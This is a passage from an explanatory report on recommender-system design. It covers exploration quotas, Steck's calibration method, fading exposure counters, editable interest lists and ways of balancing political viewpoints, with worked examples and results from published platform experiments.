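Researchers also distinguish novelty, diversity and serendipity, though *What Is Serendipity?* (2025) notes that the term "serendipity" remains ambiguous. Chen and colleagues gave a formula for each of the three.

Novelty measures how few people have consumed an item:

novelty = −log₂ (users who consumed the item ÷ all users)

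A video that half of users have watched scores 1, and a video that one in a thousand have watched scores about 10. The football podcast with thirty listeners therefore counts as extremely novel, although Martin knows football well.

Diversity is the average dissimilarity between pairs of items in a slate. If posts on the same topic count as identical and posts on different topics as completely different, it equals the share of pairs with different topics. In Martin's slate of 17 football posts, 1 recipe and 2 posts on politics, 53 of the 190 pairs have different topics, so diversity is 0.28. A slate with 7 football posts, 7 recipes and 6 posts on politics would score 0.70, though none of its subjects would be new to him.

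Serendipity is the share of recommended items that come from a topic outside the user's history and that the user enjoys. A film of the moon landing that half the platform has seen would have almost no novelty, but it would be serendipitous for a user with no history of watching films about space, though only if they liked it.

### The 2021 experiments

Chen and colleagues worked with a recommender that learns from the rewards it receives when users engage with its suggestions. They tried two ways of making it explore. The first encouraged it to spread its recommendations more evenly over the catalogue. The second multiplied the reward by four whenever a user enjoyed an item on a topic they had not engaged with for a week. Because the reward is multiplied, the recommender still gets nothing for an unfamiliar item that the user ignores, whereas a fixed bonus would have rewarded it for showing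 the item.

On recorded data, both methods raised topic diversity from 0.78 to about 0.86. But serendipity fell from 0.037 to 0.033 with the first method and rose to 0.044 with the second.

In live tests, the first method did not significantly improve users' overall enjoyment, and a stronger setting looked slightly worse. The second method improved enjoyment over six weeks and brought people back on more days. Its users also interacted with more topics each week than the control group, and the gap kept growing. A third version, which also marked past discoveries in the model's input, did better still. With it, more of the casual users, those active on one to four days in a fortnight, became frequent users.

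Chen and colleagues suggest that serendipity drives the long-term benefit. The experiments are good evidence that variety alone isn't enough, but they don't isolate the effect of serendipity, because the first method also made the recommendations less accurate than the second. Some of the benefit may have come from reviving old interests, given the one-week rule. Rewarding unfamiliar creators instead of unfamiliar topics made no difference to enjoyment, which is useful to know when writing a target.

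### Finding subjects to try

The safest unfamiliar content to recommend is similar to what the user already likes. *PIE* (Mahajan, Qu and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that recommends such content on the video service Facebook Watch. It starts from the creators the user watches, finds other people who watch them, and then finds other creators those people watch. It removes creators the user already knows and those with poor-quality videos, then chooses among the rest with Thompson sampling. A final step keeps exploratory videos at about 6% of what the user sees.

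A four-week test measured the effect of showing these videos separately from the effect of learning from the responses to them. It also counted strong connections, which are cases where a user engaged with the same creator at least a set number of times within a set period.

| Change from the old system | Engagement | Strong connections |
|---|---|---|
| Users see exploratory videos, but the ranking model does not learn from them | −0.53% | +0.55% |
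| The model learns from exploratory videos, but these users see none | +0.28% | No significant change |
| Both | No significant change | +3.50% |

The exploratory videos had a significant downside, which better training data partly offset. But the system looked for new creators rather than new topics, so a second football channel would count as a discovery for Martin. Neighbour-based methods also tend to have this weakness.

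Recommending random topics avoids this problem, but many of the recommendations fail. Suppose a platform has 760 topics and Martin would enjoy 38 of those he has never tried. A random choice would succeed one time in twenty. A few random choices are still useful because they can reveal interests that no model would have predicted.

A language model can use general knowledge from outside the platform's logs to propose subjects that are neither very close to a user's past interests nor random. *LLMs for User Interest Exploration in Large-scale Recommendation Systems* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) describes a system in which the model received two topics from a user's history and named a new one. In one example, it received buses and tropical fruit and proposed sharks and underwater diving. The 761 topics form only 579,121 pairs, so Google could generate every answer in advance and look it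 up when a user arrived. An ordinary recommender then chose videos within the new topic.

Some of the proposals had no sensible connection to the user's interests. In *User Feedback Alignment for LLM-powered Exploration in Large-scale Recommendation Systems*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) first tried training the model directly to please users. The model soon lost the ability to answer in the right format and kept proposing broadly popular topics such as "cat" and "toys". They then generated five times as many proposals and had a second model, trained on users' reactions, pick the best. Users responded better to the resulting videos, though novelty fell slightly.

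People's searches can also suggest new interests. The shopping app Dewu uses the past 30 days of searches to propose up to 16 interests per user, according to *Enhancing Serendipity Recommendation System by Constructing Dynamic User Knowledge Graphs* (2025). Two measures of novelty rose by 4.6% and 4.9% in a live test. Once people responded to a new interest, the app's other retrieval systems could also find items that matched it, so an interest that draws a response no longer needs reserved places.

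### Google's persona system

Two topics are too few to describe anyone's interests well. In *LLM-Based User Personas for Recommendations at Scale*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) instead sort a long viewing history into groups of similar videos and give the language model a few titles from each group. For every group, the model describes the interest and proposes three new ones related to it. From Martin's football videos, it might propose stadium architecture, sports medicine and penalty-kick statistics.

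Google generates the descriptions in the background, using a small model trained to imitate a larger one, so they are ready for the user's next visit. On each request, the system picks one known interest and one exploratory interest at random and retrieves videos for both. It then ranks these videos with all the other candidates as usual.

In a live test of more than 30 days, watch time rose by 0.04%, the number of active users by 0.03%, the number of topics people engaged with by 0.04%, and the number of users with several lasting new topics by 0.03%. All four gains were statistically significant but small. For someone who watches an hour a day, 0.04% is about a second and a half. The control group received neither kind of interest, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from exploration and how much from better descriptions of what people already liked.

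Videos from exploratory interests received 40.91% fewer impressions than those from known interests, but users were 13.6% more likely to watch them when they appeared. Wang, Huang and colleagues conclude that the exploratory interests lead to appealing topics that the ordinary system misses.

Stricter selection by the ranking model could produce the same pattern. Suppose each kind of interest supplies ten videos, and in each set Martin's true chances of watching them are 2%, 4%, 6% and so on up to 20%. The ranking model shows any video it scores at 10% or more. Its scores for the familiar videos are correct, so it shows six, which he watches 15% of the time on average. Its scores for the unfamiliar ones are 4 points too low, so it shows only the four with a true chance of at least 14%, which he watches 17% of the time on average. The unfamiliar videos get a third fewer impressions and their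 watch rate is 13% higher, although the two sets are equally good.

The published figures therefore suggest that the ranking model undervalues unfamiliar videos, but they don't establish that the proposed topics are better than the known ones. To find out, Google could show a small random sample of videos on both kinds of topic, regardless of their scores, and compare how often people watch them.

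The distinction matters when setting a quota because a larger one would add videos that now rank too low to be shown. In the example, the next two unfamiliar videos have chances of 12% and 10%, below the 17% average of those already shown. They are still as good as the two weakest familiar videos in the feed, so a modest increase in the quota would not make the feed worse.

### A larger gain from following up on a video

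Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *NEXT*, report a gain in watch time thirteen times as large. Their system at Meta works out what a viewer might want after a particular video and looks for it. If Martin enjoys part one of a documentary about a relegated club, the system finds part two. If a clip ends before showing the result of a challenge, the system searches for the result. In a test lasting several weeks on a platform with about 100 million users, watch time rose by 0.53% and the number of distinct videos people saw rose by 0.51%.

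These results are weak evidence that users explored new subjects. For someone who watched part one of a football documentary, part two is a new video on a familiar subject. The number of distinct videos rose by almost the same percentage as watch time, roughly as expected if people watched a little more. Liu, Yang and colleagues themselves warn that relying on chains of follow-ups may narrow what people see.

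Meta inserts a follow-up directly after a video the user liked, while Google's exploratory videos have to get past a ranking model that may undervalue them. This probably explains part of the difference in the two systems' effects, though the platforms and control systems differ too.

### How much exploration people tolerate

In *Short-Term Satisfaction and Long-Term Coverage*, Schnabel, Bennett and colleagues (2018) asked more than 600 people to choose a film and varied how many of their recommendations were exploratory. Each person saw five recommendations at a time on an invented streaming service, according to Microsoft's *Improving AI Systems with Human Feedback and no Heartburn*. Depending on the group, between none and all five were randomly chosen films.

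With one or two random films, people reported no significant loss of relevance, helpfulness or transparency. Beyond what Microsoft calls a "fairly sharp threshold", their ratings dropped and they clicked on fewer recommendations. Too much exploration can therefore be self-defeating, because the system learns little from people who have stopped responding.

The result may not apply directly to a feed. Someone choosing one film can ignore two bad suggestions out of five, but someone using an app that plays one video at a time has to watch or skip each of them. The study also covered only a single session, so it can't show whether people would tire of 40% after a month. But random films are close to a worst case, and people would probably accept a larger share of better-chosen suggestions.

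The way a recommender presents unfamiliar items also affects how well people tolerate them. In *An Empirical Analysis on Transparent Algorithmic Exploration in Recommender Systems* (Kim, 2021), 94 people chose films with two versions of a recommender. One made 40% of its recommendations random without telling users, and the other put random films in a separate, labelled panel. People interacted with an average of 1.71 random films in the labelled version and 0.97 in the other, and were more satisfied with the labelled version. A platform could therefore offer a separate section of unfamiliar content to people who want more of it than the main feed provides.

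### What the threshold means for a quota

When unfamiliar posts do harm only above a threshold, a designer can't estimate the effect of a large quota by multiplying the effect of a small one. A test of a 10% quota may find no harm even if a 50% quota would do harm, so a platform has to try several quota sizes to find where the harm begins.

A threshold also strengthens the case for spreading the posts out. Two unfamiliar posts in each of five ten-post slates may not bother anyone, but Martin might close the app if all ten unfamiliar posts came in one slate.

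Thresholds differ between people too. Suppose half of users accept at most one unfamiliar post in every five, and the other half accept up to three. A quota of two, the average, is too many for the first group and fewer than the second would accept.

Offline studies of film and music data suggest that users with short histories stop benefiting from more variety at a lower level of exploration than other users do. *Modeling User Exploration Saturation* (Ayiku, Emebo and Osei, 2026) calls this point saturation, and locates it for each user by sorting their recommendation lists by variety and finding the level beyond which more variety no longer helps. But one of the measures of benefit was whether a list contained the next item the user chose, which penalises good suggestions the user never had a chance to see.

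*Exploration on Demand* (2025) found a similar pattern using a language model as the judge. For lists of ten items, the judge preferred no exploration in 62% of cases when the user's history had ten items, and preferred exploration in 61% of cases when the history had fifty.

The live tests suggest the opposite, since casual users accounted for most of the gain in satisfied watch time from Google's personas. But that gain may have come from the known interests, and the system excluded people who had watched too little. It seems reasonable to start new users on a smaller exploration quota rather than none.

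### Setting and adjusting the quota

No experiment has established the best quota for an individual, so the numbers here are only starting points. A platform could begin with 5% of the feed, close to the 6% on Facebook Watch, and allow no more than 20% until it has tested larger shares. If Martin sees 300 videos a week, 15 of them would be unfamiliar at 5%.

Those 15 should cover two or three subjects, perhaps starting with any he has asked for. One video on each of 15 subjects would reveal very little about his interests. Even if Martin would click on 5% of astronomy videos, there is a 60% chance that he ignores the first ten and a 36% chance he ignores the first twenty.

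The platform should count lasting adoption as well as first clicks, because a click may reflect only curiosity or a good thumbnail. For example, it could count astronomy as adopted if Martin watches videos about it on at least three separate days in the four weeks after his first click, including videos he finds outside the quota. The platform also needs a comparison group with no quota, because an eclipse would lead many people to watch astronomy videos anyway.

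| Martin's response | What happens to the subject | What happens to the quota |
|---|---|---|
| He clicks once and does not return | It stays for a few more weeks | No change |
| He adopts it | It becomes a known interest, and another subject takes its places | Rises by 1 point |
| He ignores 40 videos | It rests for six months | No change |
| He taps "not interested" twice | The platform drops it | No change |
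| He rejects three subjects in a row | The platform looks for candidates in a different way | Halves, but never below 1% |

The table treats a dislike of astronomy separately from a dislike of unfamiliar subjects in general. If Martin dislikes one unfamiliar subject, that is only weak evidence that he will dislike the next, but several failures in a row suggest either that he wants less exploration or that the platform is choosing badly for him. The quota has a 1% minimum because of the second possibility. If it fell to zero, he would see no more unfamiliar videos, and the platform could not learn that its choices had been bad.

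## Limiting how far past preferences fill the feed

An exploration quota changes only the places it reserves. If one post in Martin's slate of twenty covers a new subject, sixteen of the other nineteen could still be about football, even though only 60% of his past clicks were on football. Calibration would bring football back towards 60% of the slate, and an exposure cap could keep it at or below whatever level the designer chose.

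### Why accuracy favours the main interest

Harald Steck of Netflix explained the problem in the 2018 paper that gave calibration its name in this field. Suppose a user has watched 70 romances and 30 action films, and the recommender has no other data about her. Each recommendation is a prediction of the genre of a film she will play. If the system always predicts romance, it is right 70% of the time. If it predicts romance 70% of the time and action 30% of the time, it is right 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time. A system optimized only for accuracy will therefore recommend only romances.

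Even if a recommender knows how popular each film is, it may still fill a list with one genre. In ratings from the film site MovieLens, Steck found that the most popular film in a genre is about 2.1 times as likely to be someone's choice as the tenth most popular. For a user who is 2.33 times as likely to want a romance as an action film, even the tenth romance is a more probable choice than the top action film, so the ten most probable films are all romances. By the same arithmetic, anyone whose history is more than about 68% romance gets a list with no action films.

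These results depend on counting correct guesses film by film. Suppose that the user wants a romance on 70% of evenings and an action film on the rest, and that each film of the right genre has a 20% chance of appealing to her. A list of ten romances would give her something to watch on 62% of evenings. Seven romances and three action films would do so on 70%, because the three action films add more than the last three romances would. A calibrated list can therefore be more useful even if it scores lower on film-by-film accuracy.

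### Steck's objective and one step of the algorithm

Steck's method re-ranks a list of candidates that an ordinary recommender has already scored. It looks for the list that will

maximise (1 − λ) × total score − λ × KL(history, list)

The second term is the KL divergence between the genre shares in the user's history and those in the list, with the usual 1% of the history's shares blended into the list's so that a missing genre doesn't make the divergence infinite. Steck builds the list by greedy re-ranking, adding at each step the film that gives the objective its highest value. Suppose λ is 0.2 and a romance scoring 0.30 is already first in the list. The next romance scores 0.28, and the best action film scores 0.12.

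| Film in second place | Total score | Divergence | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romance | 0.58 | 1.64 | 0.8 × 0.58 − 0.2 × 1.64 = 0.14 |
| Action | 0.42 | 0.12 | 0.8 × 0.42 − 0.2 × 0.12 = 0.31 |

The action film takes second place despite its much lower score. If λ were below about 0.095, the romance would have taken second place. If the later romances score 0.26, 0.24 and so on, and the later action films score 0.11 and 0.10, the finished list of ten has eight romances and two action films. Raising λ to 0.8 gives seven romances and three action films. So the history sets a target, and λ determines how closely the list approaches it.

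Steck proved that the greedy method makes the same choices for a closely related objective, and that its list always reaches at least 63% of the best possible value on that objective. The guarantee also holds for the first few films of a longer list, which is useful when the user sees only those. But much of the work on calibration assumes that users pay equal attention to every item. *Calibrated Recommendations for Users with Decaying Attention* (Kleinberg, Ryu and Tardos, 2023) gives algorithms with similar guarantees for users whose attention declines down the list, though it does not test them on data.

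Steck tried his method on about 10 million positive ratings by 140,000 MovieLens users. He hid 1% of the ratings and checked how many of the hidden films each list contained.

| λ | Hidden films found in the top 10 | Divergence of the top 10 | Hidden films found in the top 50 | Divergence of the top 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.9% | 0.677 | 46.4% | 0.185 |
| 0.5 | 19.9% | 0.274 | 46.4% | 0.141 |
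| 0.9 | 14.6% | 0.084 | 46.0% | 0.061 |
| 0.99 | 9.0% | 0.054 | 41.7% | 0.009 |

With λ at 0.5, the short list's divergence fell by more than half, while its accuracy fell by one percentage point. Getting close to a perfect match reduced accuracy by more than half. Longer lists lose less accuracy when calibrated, because they have room for the smaller interests without dropping the best films.

Steck suggests raising λ from the top of the list to the bottom, so that the first films stay close to the original ranking and the user's smaller interests appear further down. This would protect accuracy, but fewer people look that far down the list, so a platform that does this should weight exposure by position when it measures the result.

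### What 53 papers have tested

Corrêa da Silva and Jannach found 53 papers on calibration in a May 2025 search. Most follow Steck's method and change one part of it.

Papers usually match recommendations to the user's history by genre, and next most often by popularity. A few match groups of similar items from that history, and most match only one property at a time. They usually select from the 100 highest-scoring items, which may include too few from a user's smaller interests. Most papers use the same λ, the setting that balances relevance against matching, for every user, although several found that setting it separately for each user can improve the results. Most of these methods have not been compared on the same data.

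There is little evidence about users. Of the 53 papers, 88% report tests only on recorded data, mostly about films. Four include user studies and one includes a live test.

The largest user study, *User Perception of Fairness-Calibrated Recommendations* (Alves, Jannach and colleagues, 2024), had 500 participants and tested film lists calibrated to give more space to less popular and low-budget films. People chose more of these films and thought no less of the recommendations, but they noticed the greater fairness only when it was explained to them. In a smaller study, 32 people rated calibrated recipe suggestions slightly above ones chosen simply for variety, and both did significantly better than ones chosen only for similarity.

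The live test calibrated popularity by matching each user's list to the mix of popular and obscure titles in that user's history. Klimashevskaia, Elahi and colleagues ran it on the streaming service of the broadcaster TV 2 and reported it in *Evaluating The Effects of Calibrated Popularity Bias Mitigation* (2023). It lasted several months, according to *A Survey on Popularity Bias in Recommender Systems* (2023). Less popular titles got more exposure, and the click rate did not fall. Corrêa da Silva and Jannach take this as a sign that the loss of accuracy in offline tests may not always occur in live use. That is plausible, since offline tests penalise good suggestions that the user never saw. But the test provides little evidence about calibrating topics, which could change the feed much more noticeably.

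It also showed that deciding where "popular" ends is difficult in practice. A badly placed threshold can leave the re-ranker with almost nothing to change. *Aligning Recommendations with User Popularity Preferences* (2026) avoids the threshold by comparing the whole range of popularity in a user's recommendations and history. For example, if 80% of the items in a user's history have fewer than 500 plays, then 80% of their recommendations should too.

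### Narrow histories and old ones

Calibration matches a feed to the user's history even when that history is narrow. If a user has only ever clicked on football, a feed of twenty football posts matches her history perfectly. If her uncalibrated feed included a few posts on other topics, calibration would remove them.

Steck recognised this problem and proposed blending a general mix into the target:

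new target = β × general mix + (1 − β) × history

Suppose β is 0.1 and the general mix gives equal weight to twenty subjects. Martin's target becomes 54.5% football, 23% cooking and 14% politics, which leaves 8.5% for the seventeen subjects he has never tried. Each of those would get only a tenth of a post per slate, so it is simpler to treat them as one category and let the exploration system choose among them.

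Calibration also doesn't stop the feedback loop. Suppose Martin's feed matches his history exactly, and he clicks on 6% of the football posts, 5% of the recipes and 4% of the political posts. Football then gets 66% of his new clicks. If the platform recalculates the target every month from that month's clicks alone, football's share reaches 83% after five months. A target based on click rates instead of click counts would avoid this drift, but it would give football only 40%, which may be less than Martin wants. Using a longer history also slows the drift, but it includes tastes he has outgrown.

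Lin, Mansoury and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Static Calibration*, give the example of someone who read spy thrillers for seven years, historical novels for one year, and science fiction for the last two. If she read at a steady pace, thrillers make up 70% of her ten-year history. A list with that share would count as well calibrated, although she gave up thrillers three years ago. Halving the weight of each book for every year since she read it would cut thrillers to about 12% of the target and raise science fiction to 75%.

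How much history to use depends on the service. Lin and colleagues trained recommenders on increasingly long stretches of recent history and checked how well the results matched users' current preferences. The best stretch was five days for 1,411 users of Kuaishou and three and a half years for 865 users of the book site Goodreads, although accuracy on Goodreads kept improving with still older data. Both samples consisted of unusually active users, and a platform would learn very little from five days of history about someone who watches two videos a week.

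### Spotify's mix for the moment

A target mix based on a user's history, even recent history, is the same at breakfast and at midnight. Spotify's home page has rows of music, podcasts and audiobooks, and podcasts' share of listening varies with the hour and the day. *Calibrated Recommendations with Contextual Bandits* (Feijer, Abdollahpouri and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that predicts the right mix of music and podcasts for each visit.

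The system has a fixed set of possible mixes. A neural network uses the time, day, device, and the user's demographics and past listening to estimate, for each mix, the chance that the user will play something from the resulting page. The system picks the mix with the highest estimate and builds the page with Steck's objective, using that mix as the target instead of the user's history. It tries another mix 1.5% of the time, usually one close to the user's normal habits, because completely random mixes produced too many pages that people ignored.

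Spotify tested this against calibration to the last 90 days of listening, which had done better in offline tests than calibration to the last seven.

| Measure | Change from 90-day calibration |
|---|---|
| Podcast plays per podcast row shown | +36.6% |
| Plays per row shown, all content | +3.93% |
| Users who started playing something from the home page | +1.54% |
| Total minutes played | +1.28% |

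The system has been live since March 2025. The results are good evidence that a target based on a user's history misses something, because the control group already had a calibrated page. But the paper doesn't give the length of the test or any margins of error. The large podcast figure is also a rate, which can rise when podcasts appear at better moments, even if people don't listen to more of them. Feijer and colleagues do report that podcast listening increased too.

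However, the system doesn't limit how far past preferences fill the feed. It optimizes for the mix most likely to lead to a play, even if that mix is all music. Feijer and colleagues acknowledge that this reward measures only short-term engagement. A similar system for Martin might give him recipes at six in the evening and football at nine. Each slate would be narrower than a calibrated one, but his week as a whole could be just as varied.

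### Exposure caps and counters that fade

An exposure cap limits a topic regardless of the user's history. But a cap of eight football posts in twenty resets with each slate, so Martin can still see eighty football posts by refreshing ten times. The cap is also the same on the day of a cup final as on any other day.

A counter that fades over time deals with both problems:

new count = half of yesterday's count + posts shown today

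Suppose the count for football may not go above 20. On the day of the final, Martin can see 20 football posts if he has seen none recently. The next day his count starts at 10, so he can see 10 more, and the same is true each day after that. The counter allows a burst of interest but limits the long-run average to 10 posts a day. The count also carries over from one visit to the next, unlike X's penalty for repeated authors.

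In a gentler version, the system promotes a topic less as its count rises and more as it falls. This avoids a sudden cut-off, but a topic with very high scores may still fill the feed.

### Meta's editable interests

Meta uses a fading counter on Instagram as part of a larger system. *CLEAR* (Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues, 2026) describes how the system lets people read and edit a list of their interests in ordinary words. A language model proposes interests from recent activity, and the system displays an inferred interest only if at least three past actions support it. If a user adds "astronomy" or removes "football transfers", that choice overrides anything the model infers later.

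In a review by 393 users, about 88.5% of the displayed interests were accurate. In 41% of rejections, people said they had watched the content without being interested in it, and in 29% the interest had been temporary. A calibration target that counts every view would include both kinds of rejected interest.

Once Martin has added astronomy, four things help it reach his feed:

1. Dedicated retrieval systems look for astronomy videos, using the words of the interest and any related videos he has watched.
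2. The ranking stages give these videos a temporary bonus, since he has no record of liking them.
3. The system can reserve a few of the top positions for them.
4. A fading counter records how many astronomy videos he has seen, including any that the ordinary recommender found. A high count weakens further promotion, and a low one can trigger a new search.

Meta randomly divided users into five groups to test how much each part of the system contributed. The first group had the full system, and each later group had one layer fewer than the group before it. Meta measured whether a newly added interest produced a matching video the same day.

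| Layer removed, in this order | Further loss in same-day delivery |
|---|---|
| Ranking bonuses for added interests | 8.7 points |
| Reserved top positions | 11.1 points |
| Filters for unwanted content | No measurable change |
| Dedicated retrieval | 13.7 points |
| All layers together | 33.5 points |

The individual losses would probably have differed if Meta had removed the layers in another order. Meta removed the retrieval layer last, when no bonuses or reserved positions remained to help its videos, and that removal still caused the largest loss. This supports the earlier point that a re-ranker can't deliver a mix that retrieval doesn't supply. For the first 16 videos alone, Guo and colleagues found that each of the three layers accounted for 12 to 13 points.

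With all components switched on, the average user received a matching video on the same day for 79.6% of newly added interests. Many of those interests would have got one anyway, because the ordinary recommender sometimes finds suitable videos.

Keeping each interest supplied with videos is a separate problem. Meta's old policy stopped searching for videos on interests past a certain age. The replacement, which Guo and colleagues call replenishment, keeps some capacity for the newest interests and gives most of the rest to those that have gone longest without exposure. In a seven-day test, the share of active interests with a matching video that the user watched for at least three seconds rose by 8.34%. A separate six-day test compared the fading counter with an older one that updated daily. With the fading counter, days on which one interest flooded the feed fell by 15.4%, by Meta's own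 measure.

Removing an interest is harder than adding one, because the ordinary recommender keeps supplying similar videos. Meta tested a rule that also lowers the scores of videos resembling the unwanted subject. Compared with the existing filter, it reduced the reappearance of removed interests by 11.8% on the same day and by 24.0% after 28 days. This may be the paper's most useful result for someone who wants less of an old preference.

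All these experiments measure whether people receive what they asked for, not their wellbeing or whether their feeds become broader. Martin could add "penalty shoot-outs", "goalkeepers" and "stadiums", and all three would count as successes even if his feed became no broader. In the slider experiment on political news, giving people control over their feeds did not make the feeds more diverse on average.

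People liked 11.55% of the videos they had requested, compared with 9.90% of other recommendations, but they were also more likely to skip the requested videos within three seconds and watched them for 10% less time. These are simple comparisons between different videos, so they can't establish why the reactions differed, but they suggest that a ranking based mainly on watch time would push down some of the content people had asked for.

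### Changing the training data instead of the list

Calibration and caps correct the output of a model that has learned from its own past recommendations. *ConAlign* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Kuaishou that changes the model's training instead and sets no target for the final list.

Kuaishou occasionally picks a video at random from the full pool of candidates and inserts it at a random position in a feed, bypassing the ranking model. This shows how people react to videos the model would not have chosen for them. These videos make up a negligible share of the feed, so the data are scarce.

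ConAlign therefore uses two neural networks. A large one learns from the ordinary logs. A small one learns from the random videos, but takes the large network's internal description of the user and video as part of its input. Training minimises

error on random videos + weight × distance between the two networks' internal descriptions

The distance counts only for examples where the large network made the better prediction, so the small network learns from the large one without copying all its mistakes. Kuaishou then ranks videos by the small network's predictions.

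Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of removing the second term on a public set of music ratings, using a score that is 0.5 for random ordering and 1 for perfect ordering. On songs that people had chosen to rate, the small network scored 0.629 without the term, compared with 0.654 for the full system. On randomly chosen songs, the two scores were almost equal. So the link between the networks mainly protects performance on familiar content.

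The live test covered 10% of Kuaishou's traffic.

| Measure | Change | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Daily active users | +0.069% | 0.01% to 0.13% |
| Seven-day retention measure | +0.029% | 0.005% to 0.055% |
| Categories with enough positive feedback in a week | +0.097% | 0.01% to 0.18% |
| Concentration of categories in a session | −0.083% | −0.15% to −0.02% |
| Watch time | +0.075% | −0.06% to 0.20% |

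The feed became very slightly broader, with no measurable loss of watch time. If the average user had ten active categories, a rise of 0.097% would add one category for about every hundred users. Better training data therefore can't replace a composition goal for a platform that wants a visible change in the mix. But it can make the goal easier to meet, because a model that predicts Martin's response to astronomy more accurately will choose better posts for the places a quota reserves.

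### Choosing between calibration, a cap and a quota

The choice depends on how a user's feed compares with their history. A designer can begin by comparing football's share of Martin's recent history with its share of his feed over the same period.

| Football in his history | Football in his feed | Suitable tool | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 85% | Calibration | The feed leaves out interests he already has |
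| 85% | 85% | Exploration quota | Calibration would change nothing |
| 60% | 60% on average, 95% on some days | Cap with a fading counter | The average is fine but the bursts are not |

The rule needs a user history long enough to be reliable and recent enough to be relevant. A small quota is safer for new users, whose histories are too short to calibrate to.

A platform can also combine all three by setting aside the quota first, calibrating the remaining places and keeping the cap as a backstop. In a slate of twenty with one post on a new subject, calibration would divide the other nineteen into eleven on football, five recipes and three on politics. A cap of eight football posts would override the calibration in every slate. A cap that far below a user's history needs a separate justification, the simplest being that Martin had asked for less football.

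## Balancing political viewpoints

Martin's past political clicks were all on left-leaning posts, so a calibrated feed would keep showing him political posts only from the left. To include other positions, a platform must identify each post's position, choose a mix and find posts to fill it. In five large experiments, researchers have partly tested whether changing the mix benefits users like him or anyone else.

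### Four ways to label a viewpoint

The easiest method is to rate each outlet and give all its articles the same score. At the ratings company Ad Fontes Media, for example, trained coders judge articles and broadcasts for political bias and reliability. An outlet's score can be wrong for a single article. *Constructing Political Coordinates* (Earl, Ding and colleagues, 2025) used articles labelled this way. A report that an American envoy had paused talks with the Taliban counted as moderately liberal, and a defence secretary's warning about troops in Syria counted as moderately conservative, though neither headline takes a side.

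A platform can also label a source by its audience. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, used a Facebook model that places each user on a scale from 0 (left) to 1 (right). They gave each page the average score of the people who followed it or shared its posts. This works for millions of pages that no expert has rated, but it measures a page's audience rather than its content, so a fishing page with conservative followers counts as conservative even if it never mentions politics. The method also needs enough followers to average. Yu, Haroon and colleagues (2024), in *Nudging recommendation algorithms increases news consumption and diversity on YouTube*, could estimate slant from Twitter audiences for 85% of news videos and 72% of other political videos.

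The third method is to read the post and decide which side it takes on an issue. This comes closest to what people mean by a viewpoint, but its accuracy varies by issue. In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4V, an early image-reading model, guess which side YouTube videos took from how they appeared in a list of recommendations. The model was right for 91% of videos on the minimum wage and 69% of those on gun control. Newer models with the full transcript should do better, but even a careful reader can miss slant that comes from what an article leaves out.

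Labelling errors distort a viewpoint quota most when one side is rare. Suppose 90% of the political posts retrieved for Martin lean left, and the software labels 84% of posts correctly, whichever side they are on. Of every 1,000 posts, it correctly labels 84 as right-leaning and mislabels 144 left-leaning posts as right-leaning. If the platform fills a quota from the posts labelled "right", nearly two-thirds of them will actually lean left, the side Martin already reads.

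The last method labels how an article frames an issue, often with a standard list of 15 frames that includes economics, morality, crime and fairness. A frame doesn't identify a side, because one supporter of the rent bill may write about fairness and another about the economy.

The four labels can differ for a single article. Suppose a conservative business newspaper publishes a column supporting the left-wing government's rent bill. The columnist argues that high rents stop companies from hiring, and most people who share the column are on the left.

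| What the platform labels | Result |
|---|---|
| Source | Right |
| Audience | Left |
| Stance | For the government's bill |
| Frame | Economic |

A source-based rule would count this column as the opposing view Martin lacks, even though it supports the side he already reads. For balancing views on issues, stance is the best label where the software can identify it accurately enough, and source is the fallback where it can't. Reviewers can then concentrate on posts where the two labels conflict.

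### Choosing a target

*YouTube, The Great Radicalizer?* (2022), an audit of YouTube's recommendations, describes the best mix of neutral, congenial and opposing views as an open normative question. Designers have four main options.

Equal shares are easy to check, but they give a position held by few people as much room as one held by half the country.

Matching each view's share of posts to its share of public support avoids this. If 55% of people support the rent bill, 35% oppose it and 10% want something else, the posts would be split in the same proportions. The platform then needs a reliable poll on every issue, and a view held by 3% of people would be missing from most slates. Public opinion also depends partly on what people have heard, so if a good argument has been neglected, this target can keep it neglected.

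A platform could set a minimum share of opposing content for each user, such as a quarter of political posts. According to Nyhan and colleagues, only 32% of American Facebook users got a quarter or more of their political content from sources on the other side in the summer of 2020, so this minimum would have changed the feeds of about two-thirds of users. Few posts would be involved, though, because political content made up 6.9% of what the median user saw. A user who sees 300 posts a week would see about 20 political ones, and five of those would have to come from the other side. The platform would also have to infer each user's politics, which is sensitive information and hard to get right for people with mixed views.

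The fourth option is variety within each issue. A feed with five left-leaning and five right-leaning posts can still show Martin only one side of each debate, if all five from the left are about rent and all five from the right are about immigration. Earl and colleagues use the term "pointed diversity" for recommendations that differ in slant from what the user has read on the same topic.

For a general-purpose feed, a minimum for each main position on an issue is probably the easiest target to defend. For example, the platform could promise that anyone who reads a lot about the rent bill will see at least one serious post from each main position every week. The platform could do this without knowing which position the reader holds.

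### False balance

Balance can mislead when people disagree about a fact. Suppose every official measure shows that rents rose by 8% last year and one politician insists that they fell. A feed that gave both claims equal space would wrongly suggest that the evidence is divided, an error known as false balance.

The rent debate also includes questions of value, such as whether landlords or taxpayers should pay for cheaper housing. Evidence alone can't settle these questions, so a balance rule makes sense for them. But many articles mix facts and values, and a platform can't check every sentence.

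One solution is to filter outlets for reliability before balancing viewpoints. Yu and colleagues used only news outlets with a reliability score above 40 from Ad Fontes, and then mixed left, centre and right. They also excluded outlets with a bias score outside −18 to 18, so the left and right outlets they included were fairly mild. A filter like this keeps out many false claims, but a position gets no space if no outlet that holds it meets the standard, and its supporters will reasonably ask who chose the raters.

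### Why two-party labels travel badly

A left-right scale suits the United States better than most countries because two parties dominate its politics, but even there it hides many differences in opinion. Earl and colleagues used nine political groups from a Pew Research Center survey. One group, about 8% of the public, leans left on health care and welfare but right on immigration and the military.

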